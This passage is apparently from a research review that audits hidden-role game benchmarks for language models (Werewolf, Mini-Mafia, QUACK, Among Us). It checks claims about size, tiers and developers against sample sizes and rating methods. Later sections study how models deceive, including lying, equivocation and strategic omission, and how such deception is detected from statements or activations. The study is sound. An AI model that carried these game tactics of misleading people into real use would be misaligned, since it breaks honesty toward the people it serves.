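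|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 36% (28–44) | 42% | 16% | 2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 59% (51–66) | 55% | 62% | 3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 65% (57–72) | 60% | 74% | 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16% (11–23) | 20% | 5% | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37% (29–46) | 45% | 14% | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63% (55–71) | 59% | 74% | 4 |

Random voting would pick a werewolf 40–43% of the time. The two 4-billion-parameter models are close to that rate, and Qwen3-1.7B is far below it. Villagers in the same game often vote together, so the true intervals could be up to twice as wide, but the 29-point difference between the smallest and largest Gemma models would survive even at that width.

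Larger models do clearly better in Werewolf and Undercover, but not in Spyfall or Insider. From smallest to largest, the three Gemma models succeeded 40%, 68% and 75% of the time in Undercover. In the same order, they voted for the Spy 60%, 61% and 51% of the time in Spyfall, and found the hidden player 44%, 20% and 19% of the time in Insider.

In Resistance, a useful measure of minority-side play is how often a Spy who leads a mission proposes a team with at least one Spy, since the mission can't be sabotaged without one. Random teams would include a Spy 79% of the time. From smallest to largest, the Gemma models included one in 44%, 63% and 74% of the teams they proposed as Spies, and the Qwen3 models in 48%, 57% and 60%. The rise from the smallest to the largest Gemma is 30 points, with an interval from 11 to 49, while the Qwen3 rise of 12 points could be chance. The smallest models kept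 Spies off their teams more often than random choice would. They may have been trying to look trustworthy, or they may have been pursuing the wrong side's goal.

### Last overall, first in Insider

Qwen3-1.7B has the lowest rating of the ten models, both overall and in the hidden-role games, yet it ranks first in the game Insider. The Citizens ask yes-or-no questions to find a word that the Insider already knows, and everyone loses if nobody finds it. If someone finds the word, the Citizens still have to identify the Insider.

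He et al. traced the result to bad questions. Qwen3-1.7B's Citizens got a "yes" to only 16% of their questions, compared with 39–71% for the other models. The Insider therefore had to name the word, and was the only player to guess it in 80% of these games. One Citizen then accused the Insider, the others repeated the accusation word for word, and they caught the Insider in 76% of the games in which someone found the word. GPT-5-mini's Citizens found the word together, which left no obvious suspect, and caught the Insider only 26% of the time.

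The model played 54 games of Insider, 27 of them as the Citizens. Even if the word was guessed in all 27, the interval around 76% would run from about 57% to 88%. That is still well above GPT-5-mini's rate, so the difference in catching the Insider is probably real, but it isn't evidence of better deduction. A benchmark that used only Insider would reward the weakest questioner, because its opponent has to give itself away.

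### How much of the gap is rule-following

Small models also break more rules. He et al. could not use 11.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's replies as written, compared with 0.6% of GPT-5-mini's. Most of the failures came from Bohnanza, a card-trading game. Without it, failure rates range from 0.05% to 5.9% across models. The harness treats an unreadable reply as no action.

An error rate of 5.9% could still matter. If the four village players make a total of 16 decisions in a game of Werewolf, and errors are independent, at least one decision would fail in 62% of games. But the paper gives only the lowest and highest rates and does not report hidden-role games separately, so readers cannot subtract the effect of forfeited actions from any step on the two ladders.

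With 27 games and four village seats, a model could cast 108 village votes on the first day. Gemma3-27B cast all 108 and Qwen3-1.7B cast 84. Some of the 24 missing votes probably belonged to players who had died during the night, but others may have been unreadable. The analysis also counts a vote for a dead player as wrong, while the random baseline chooses only among the living. This could help explain why Qwen3-1.7B did so much worse than random, and why the accuracy of all three models with 4 billion parameters or fewer fell on the second day, when more players were dead, though persuasive werewolves could produce the same pattern.

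A separate experiment suggests that invalid votes are not the main reason smaller models lose. He et al. replayed the same Werewolf deals without discussion but kept the votes and night actions. The gap between the best and worst of the ten models shrank from 725 to 232 Elo points. If small models lost mainly because the harness could not read their votes, most of the gap should have remained. Replacing the discussion with a private reasoning turn did little to restore the village's success, so what players said to each other mattered most. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because removing discussion also removes unreadable speeches, and a lost vote matters less when everyone is guessing.

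Some failures are legal moves that defeat their own purpose. In Chameleon, Citizens should hint at the secret word without revealing it, but Qwen3-1.7B's Citizens gave the word itself as a clue in every game. An error count would not include these clues, and recounting only the games without errors would not filter them out. The failure could be classed as poor social skill or poor understanding of the rules, depending partly on definitions, but it is weak evidence that the model cannot detect lies.

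### Product tiers in Game Arena

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested two models from each of four developers in Werewolf games played by a mix of models. The intervals below combine each pair's published intervals as if their errors were independent, which is only roughly true because the models played in the same games.

| Higher tier | Lower tier | Gap in game-theoretic rating | Gap in Elo |
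|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (−1.12%) | GPT-5 mini (−6.78%) | 5.66 points (4.4 to 7.0) | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (−1.31%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (−3.67%) | 2.36 points (1.4 to 3.3) | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (0.10%) | Gemini 3 Flash (−0.36%) | 0.46 points (0.1 to 0.8) | 27 |
| Grok 4 (−5.28%) | Grok 4.1 Fast (−5.23%) | −0.05 points (−1.3 to 1.2) | −11 |

The higher tier is reliably ahead in three pairs, and the two Grok models are indistinguishable. The Gemini gap is about twice the Claude gap under Elo but only about a fifth of it under the game-theoretic rating, because the equilibrium compresses the best models' ratings near zero. The data therefore do not show whether Google's tiers or Anthropic's differ more.

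The GPT pair has by far the largest gap under both schemes, but its two models are different versions, so some of GPT-5.2's lead may come from newer training. In the Grok pair, the faster model has the later version number, which could hide an advantage of the higher tier. Only the Claude and Gemini pairs compare tiers of the same version.

GPT-5 mini did badly in every role, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast had particular trouble as the seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these two models struggle to share private information without drawing suspicion.

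A lead in Werewolf is weak evidence that one model tier is better in general. In the same project's poker games, Gemini 3 Flash won money while Gemini 3 Pro lost it, but Grok 4 finished far ahead of Grok 4.1 Fast.

In He and colleagues' hidden-role games, GPT-4o also rates above GPT-4o mini, by 69 points with a corrected interval of about 15 to 120. GPT-5-mini, from a later generation, rates at least as high as GPT-4o, so a "mini" label is a poor guide to ratings across generations, even within one company.

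### The small winners in Mini-Mafia

Costa and Vicente found no uniform advantage for larger models in Mini-Mafia. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini detected the mafioso in 85.7% of games, compared with 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 Mini was the best at disclosing what it knew as the detective. They describe smaller models as repeatedly beating their "flagship counterparts". But the ten models they tested do not include Grok 3 or GPT-5, so both results compare models from different families and cannot separate the effect of size from that of family.

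Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are the only pair from neighbouring tiers of one developer, and their version numbers differ slightly. The table gives wins in 500 games per role, 100 with each of five companion models. The villager's win rates differ a little from the published accuracies, which the paper does not define.

| Role | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 3 Mini | GPT-5 Mini |
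|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 358 | 272 | 418 | 289 |
| Detective | 360 | 354 | 364 | 370 |
| Mafioso | 186 | 178 | 177 | 142 |

Opus's win rate as the villager was 17 percentage points higher than Sonnet's, with an interval from 11 to 23. Their results as the detective and the mafioso were too close to separate. Opus's lead as the villager also depended on the companion model. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 3 Mini, Opus won 253 of 300 games and Sonnet won 168. With DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral 7B, Opus won 105 of 200 and Sonnet won 104.

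Grok 3 Mini's lead over Opus as the villager is 12 points (7 to 17), so it was the best detector in this setting. GPT-5 Mini's first place as the detective is much less certain. It won ten more games than Opus, a lead of two points with a margin of error of 5.5. Sonnet's last place as the villager is also uncertain, because Mistral 7B won only six more games.

Formatting could also have affected the villager's results. A vote has to begin with the name of the player to arrest, and the harness replaces an unreadable vote with a random one. With two other players alive, a random vote is correct half of the time, which is close to Sonnet's published accuracy. In a game that Costa and Vicente print as an example of poor detection, Sonnet's message leans towards believing the detective, but its recorded vote is to arrest her. Sonnet may have switched its choice, its reply may have been unreadable,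 or the reply may have opened with her name for another reason. The paper does not show the reply behind the vote or report how many votes the harness replaced. Random replacement cannot explain all of Sonnet's results, because they varied considerably between companions.

The open-weight models in Mini-Mafia fit the pattern on the two ladders. As the detective, Llama 3.1 8B won 113 of 500 games, Mistral 7B won 252 and Qwen2.5 7B won 251, while the seven commercially hosted models won between 317 and 370. But size does not explain the difference among the three small models. Llama won so few games because it didn't reveal its role in 69.9% of its games as the detective.

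#### Does the single exchange explain the conflict?

A villager in Mini-Mafia votes only once and does not have to follow several days of votes and deaths. If larger models are better mainly at keeping track of a long game, they would have less of an advantage here.

The Werewolf votes partly support this explanation. Gemma3-27B's accuracy was 18 points above Gemma3-4B's on the first day and 58 points above it on the second. For Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B, the difference grew from 14 to 60 points. But the second-day figures come from only 21 to 34 votes per model, and only some games lasted that long.

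The claims compare different things, which explains most of the conflict without appealing to the game's short length. In comparisons between models from the same developer, Claude Opus is ahead of Claude Sonnet both in Werewolf and as the Mini-Mafia villager. The surprising results come from comparing Grok or GPT with Claude. The settings also differed, since GPT-5 Mini used minimal reasoning effort as a companion in Mini-Mafia but its default effort in He and colleagues' tournament. Running the three Gemma models through Mini-Mafia with the same five companions would take 4,500 games and test the single-exchange explanation directly.

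### Training an 8B model to beat GPT-5

The MindGames competition gives a different reason not to judge models by parameter count alone. *MINDGAMES* reports that the team In2AI used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on the competition's games, and that the resulting agent took first place in a division with no size limit, ahead of a GPT-5 agent that relied on prompting alone.

In Colonel Blotto, the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames, a small model trained for the task outperformed GPT-5, which was not trained for it. This shows that training can outweigh size in those games, none of which has secret teams, but a trained GPT-5 might have done better still. In2AI's first place may not have been secure either, since its final score was 38.0 and the second-placed team's was 37.1.

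Some evidence from Secret Mafia suggests that model size alone doesn't predict results. Wang and colleagues added a memory and deduction module to their model, and its win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After they trained the same system on games played by stronger models, the win rate rose to 45%, with no change in model size. They don't report the number of games, and the two lower rates would fit 3 and 2 wins in just 12 games.

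Ratings from the two Secret Mafia divisions cannot settle the question either, because they come from separate pools, and Wang and colleagues advise against comparing them strictly.

### Size claims against the checks

"Pass" in the size column means both parameter counts are public and the models belong to the same release of one family. "Untested" means the published data are not enough to decide.

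| Claim | Size isolated | Rules and false beliefs | Roles | Teammates and opponents | Number of games | Rating method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B beats Gemma3-4B in hidden-role games | Pass | Untested | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gemma3-27B beats Gemma3-12B | Pass | Untested | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Qwen3-32B beats Qwen3-1.7B | Pass | Untested | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
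| GPT-4o beats GPT-4o mini | Untested | Untested | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro beat their lower tiers in Werewolf | Untested | Untested | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Grok 4 beats Grok 4.1 Fast in Werewolf | Untested | Untested | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Claude Opus 4.1 detects better than Claude Sonnet 4 | Untested | Untested | Pass | Fail: no lead with two of five companions | Pass | Pass |
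| Smaller models detect better, as Grok 3 Mini against Claude Sonnet 4 | Fail | Untested | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Smaller models disclose better, as GPT-5 Mini against Claude Opus 4.1 | Fail | Untested | Pass | Fail: behind with three of five companions | Fail | Pass |
| A trained 8B model beats GPT-5 in hidden-role games | Fail | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

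## Which differences between model families survive

Most benchmarks test only one or two models per developer, and models from different developers can differ in size, training data, default settings and much else. A gap between two such models may be real but still be weak evidence about their developers' other models.

### An audit of Foaster's Werewolf leaderboard

In 2025, the French start-up Foaster ran a Werewolf tournament among seven models. Every pair met ten times, so each model played 60 games. In each game, one model played both werewolves and the other played all four villagers, including a seer and a witch. The players elected a mayor, who broke ties. The table shows the top three models, with Wilson intervals calculated from the published win rates.

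| Model | Wins in 60 games | Win rate (95% interval) | Elo | Elo as werewolves | Elo as village |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58 | 96.7% (89–99) | 1492 | 1508 | 1476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | 63.3% (51–74) | 1261 | 1163 | 1360 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 51.7% (39–64) | 1188 | 1103 | 1273 |

Foaster's published material allows some of the checks but not others:

| Check | What Foaster published | Result |
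|---|---|---|
| Broken rules | One case of a Qwen3 werewolf repeatedly trying to vote for itself, but no error counts | Untested |
| False beliefs | Several examples, but no rates | Untested |
| Roles | Equal numbers of games on each side | Pass |
| Teammates and opponents | Single-model teams, with every pair meeting | Pass, with a small bias towards the strongest model |
| Number of games | 60 per model, without intervals | Pass for first place, fail for second |
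| Rating method | Elo, without intervals or the update rule | Untested, but win rates give the same top three |

The bias arises because no model plays itself, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had to face GPT-5 ten times and GPT-5 never did. GPT-5 lost only two games in all. Depending on how many of those two Gemini 2.5 Pro won, GPT-5 won 48 to 50 of its 50 games against the other five models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won 36 to 38. GPT-5's lead is 33 percentage points over all games, but between 20 and 28 against those five models. If the lead is only 20 points, GPT-5 also won all ten games against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it ranks first either way.

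Second place is uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12 points, but the interval runs from −6 to 29. Results for single matchups are even less certain, because each model played only five games as the werewolves against any given village. A model that lost all five could still have a true win rate as high as 43%. Foaster sees rock-paper-scissors patterns in these matchups, but five games each are too few to establish them.

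#### Deceivers and defenders

Foaster's data don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is more of a defender than the average model in the pool, though Foaster calls it the clearest defensive specialist. Its village rating is 197 points above its werewolf rating, but village ratings are 98 points higher on average across all seven models, so only 99 points of the gap are specific to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each rating is based on 30 games, so the margin of error for a gap between two ratings is at least 175 points.

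The rules may explain part of the average gap. Foaster gives two versions of the werewolves' winning condition. Under the first they have to outnumber the villagers, and under the second they only have to match them. If the witch saves the first victim and every vote exiles a random survivor, the village wins 38% of games under the first version and 8% under the second. Some published games include a vote with two werewolves and two villagers left, so they probably used the first version.

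Foaster also measures "manipulation success", the share of days on which the players exile a villager while the model plays the werewolves. GPT-5's rate on the first day was about 93%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 60%, Kimi K2's was 53% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 50%. The other three models had lower rates. After a kill on the first night, three of the five survivors are villagers, so a random exile would hit a villager 60% of the time, or 67% if nobody had died. Only GPT-5 exceeded these baselines. Villages found the other models' werewolves at least about as often as they would have by chance, although Foaster interprets those models' rates as showing that they can force a wrong exile early on.

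The leaderboard does not rank developers either. OpenAI made both the top-ranked model, GPT-5, and the bottom-ranked one, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI's three models have an average rating of 1215, compared with 1225 for Google's two.

### Game Arena's order of developers

In Game Arena's Werewolf results from early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were behind the two Gemini models, and xAI's Grok models were much lower. If we treat the published intervals as independent, Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 1.2 points in the game-theoretic rating (0.6 to 1.8), and Claude Opus 4.5 leads the better Grok model by 3.9 (2.9 to 5.0). GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by only 0.2 points (−0.7 to 1.1), so those two are tied.

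Gemini 3 Pro's lead is reliable but small. It is 41 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, so it would win about 56% of games where the two are on opposite sides. The gap would probably be larger if every player on a team were the same model.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also ran chess and poker tournaments, and the ranking of developers changes from game to game. The table lists each developer's best model.

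| Developer | Werewolf (game-theoretic rating) | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds won per 100 hands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.10%, Gemini 3 Pro | 1325, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash |
| OpenAI | −1.12%, GPT-5.2 | 1009, o3 | 46.6, GPT-5.2 |
| Anthropic | −1.31%, Claude Opus 4.5 | 236, Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| xAI | −5.23%, Grok 4.1 Fast | 773, Grok 4 | 27.1, Grok 4 |

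Grok 4 beat Claude Opus 4.5 in both games without conversation, so a general weakness at games does not explain why Grok 4 did so much worse in Werewolf. The table is also a reason to be careful with combined rankings. The leaderboard in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* gives each of its ten games equal weight so that a game with many matches can't dominate, but the choice of games still affects which developer comes first.

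#### What the tournament leaves open

All eight models used the same harness and prompt, were assigned roles at random, and played against a mix of models in enough games to make luck a minor factor. Each model ran with its provider's default sampling settings and generation limits. The comparison therefore includes those defaults, and a model's rank might change if its provider changed them.

The rules may also bias the results, because Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues balanced them using games in which Gemini 3 Pro filled every seat. It is unclear which models this helped. The new rules mainly target the pairing of a self-declared seer with a protective doctor, so they would have hurt Gemini if it was unusually good at this strategy and helped it if it was unusually good at playing without it. Running the same eight models under the standard rules would show whether the ranking changes.

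Google DeepMind also has an interest in the outcome, because it develops Gemini and runs the benchmark with Kaggle, which Google owns. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, nevertheless describes the platform as independent. However, Gemini 3 Pro placed eighth of ten in the published poker results, and outsiders can check the Werewolf result because the harness and game records are public.

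The Werewolf leaderboard that Kelly presents dates from 22 January 2026, and a developer's position can change with its next model. Clocktower Radio, which includes more recent models, has ranked Kimi K2.6 first, with a rating of 1747 ± 105 after 34 matches, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro second, with 1743 ± 101 after 26. Moonshot AI and Xiaomi, the Chinese companies that developed these models, have no model in Game Arena's Werewolf tournament.

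The ranking of Kimi and MiMo is clearly unsettled, and so is whether MiMo's win rate depends more on which side it plays. Kimi won 76% of its games on the good side and 74% on the evil side, while MiMo won 88% and 58%. MiMo's drop is 28 points larger than Kimi's, but the interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 58 points, which includes zero.

### Claude as the deceiver in QUACK

The most direct comparison of different developers' models as deceivers comes from QUACK, the game in which one Duck tries to kill five Geese. Each of three models played the Duck 90 times, 30 against each model's Geese. The table shows how often the Duck won, with the published intervals for the totals.

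| Duck | Against Claude Opus 4.7 | Against Gemini 3.1 Pro | Against GPT-5.5 | Total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 13.3% (6.7–20.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 32.2% (23.3–42.2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 27.8% (17.8–38.9) |

Claude won 12 games and Gemini won 29. This difference (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.004) remains significant after Holm's correction for three pairs. Claude also did worse than Gemini against every set of Geese, so the result does not depend on one unusual opponent. Claude's deficit to GPT-5.5 is less certain, because its *p*-value of 0.026 is just above Holm's threshold of 0.025. Gemini and GPT-5.5 are too close to separate.

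The weakness appears only when Claude is the deceiver. As the Geese, Claude won 74.4% of games and Gemini 71.1%. The gap between them changes by 22 points between the two sides (interval roughly 5 to 40). This is decent evidence that Claude Opus 4.7 was worse at deceiving in this game, relative to its play on the other side. The evidence covers one map, one set of rules and one model from each developer, and Yuan and colleagues don't report how many actions were invalid.

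#### A gap in lie detection that mostly disappears

Yuan and colleagues also report a large gap in catching liars. After meetings in which the Duck told a checkable lie, Claude's Geese ejected it 58.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5.5's Geese.

Much of this gap may come from games in which the Duck made no checkable claims. As with the false-claim rates, these games probably entered the averages as zeros. The published shares of true and false claims imply 29 such games for Claude's Geese and eight for GPT-5.5's. Without them, the detection rates would be about 86% and 95%, a gap of nine points instead of 28. Readers could check this against the released logs.

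### Does Claude lose because it will not lie?

Training a model to be honest might make it worse at playing a werewolf. Results from QUACK seem to fit this explanation: as the Duck, Claude made false statements in 19.8% of its checkable claims, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.5 and 24.5% for Gemini. But these averages appear to include games without checkable claims. Excluding those games (15 for Claude, six for GPT-5.5 and 19 for Gemini) raises the rates to about 24%, 24% and 31%.

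On these figures, Claude and GPT-5.5 made false claims equally often and each killed about 1.7 times per game, but Claude won half as many games. Reluctance to lie could therefore explain part of the gap in wins between Claude and Gemini, but hardly any of the gap between Claude and GPT-5.5. Some of the false claims were probably honest mistakes, so the rates of deliberate lying might differ more than the rates of false claims.

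Results from other games give little support to the idea that Claude is reluctant to lie. In Mini-Mafia, Claude Opus 4.1 won 186 of 500 games as the mafioso and GPT-5 Mini won 142, a difference of nine percentage points (interval 3 to 15). *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes models in Blood on the Clocktower carrying out secret schemes that require them to improvise bluffs. Many current models will evidently lie when a game instructs them to.

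#### Deceiving without a false statement

A count of false statements also misses much of the deception in these games. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), an Among Us study by Milkowski and Weninger found that models deceived mainly by equivocating and seldom lied outright. QUACK's prompt also advises the Duck to mix true information with strategic omissions. A model that tends to avoid lying could follow that advice and still play well.

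*Among Us: A Sandbox for Measuring and Detecting Agentic Deception* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses a text version of Among Us to study this more closely. The researchers tried to detect deception from the models' internal activations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) later collected statements that seven models made in the game's meetings. A judge model compared each statement with what the speaker knew, and the researchers kept only the statements on which two passes of the judge agreed. This separates lies from honest mistakes much better than QUACK's rule, which classifies false claims by the speaker's side.

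The collection cannot show which developer's models lie most. It excludes statements that mislead without asserting anything false, which may be the main form of deception. Crewmates also rarely lie, so all 1,616 examples of lying Crewmates come from models told to assert a particular falsehood. These examples suit the collection's purpose of testing lie detectors, but they don't show how often each model family lies without being told to.

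Win rates in Among Us would not isolate skill at deception either. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks, so an Impostor's win rate depends partly on how efficiently the Crewmates work. If they are slow, a rating based on wins would overstate the Impostor's skill at deception.

A better test of reluctance to lie would have every model play the deceiver under two prompts, identical except that one says all players have agreed to lying as part of the game. If Claude improved much more with the added statement than the other models did, reluctance would be a good explanation.

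### Style, slips and coordination

The Werewolf games that He and colleagues ran without discussion showed that what players say matters. *Lies We Can See* also cites Hoodwinked, a 2023 study by O'Gara, which found that stronger models deceive better mainly because they argue more persuasively, not because they act differently.

Foaster's games suggest more specific causes. Werewolves played by Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS all revealed whom they had attacked, which an ordinary villager could not know. Two GPT-OSS werewolves defended themselves with almost the same speech, and a villager noticed. A model could lose many games through such slips without being reluctant to lie. The repeated speech is also partly a result of single-model teams, since two different models would be less likely to produce the same speech.

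Foaster also writes a personality profile of each model, but these profiles are weaker evidence. It describes Grok 4 and GPT-5 mini, which come from different developers, in exactly the same words, as assertive, combative enforcers who build voting blocs and chase momentum. Either the two models play alike or the descriptions are too generic to distinguish them. Counts of slips, repeated phrases and changed votes would be more useful.

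Wording alone probably matters less than content, since the replay experiment by Li and colleagues found no clear effect of rewording on votes. If one family argues better than another, the difference is more likely to lie in what its models reveal, whom they accuse and how consistent their stories are.

### Fit to the harness and earlier training

Even a shared harness may suit some models better than others. When a log becomes too long for a model in Game Arena, the harness keeps the most recent 75% and tries again. A model with a smaller context window would lose early votes and accusations sooner and appear to have a worse memory. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues don't report how often this happened. It may be rare in eight-player games with short debates, but a count for each model would show whether it was.

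Prompts can also favour one model, as the shorter prompt in Mini-Mafia suggests, but training can have a much larger effect than prompting. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* reports that training Qwen3-4B on three social games raised its win rate against Gemma-3-27B from 33% to 81% on those games and from 39% to 54% on three others. Prompting strategies added only about six points across the same six games.

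If a developer has trained its models on similar games, that practice could explain a lead of 10 or 20 points. Practice on different games might also be enough, given the 15-point gain on games the model hadn't trained on. That result comes from a small model with plenty of room to improve, so a frontier model might gain less. But developers seldom disclose such training, and readers can't tell from a win rate whether a model has practised hidden-role games or became a better liar through general training.

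Testing two or more models from each developer in at least two harnesses and several unfamiliar games would help separate these explanations. If a gap appeared in only one harness, fit with that harness would be the likely cause. If it appeared only in well-known games such as Werewolf, practice with those games would be more plausible. A gap that held for several models in all these conditions would be much better evidence of a difference between families than any single leaderboard.
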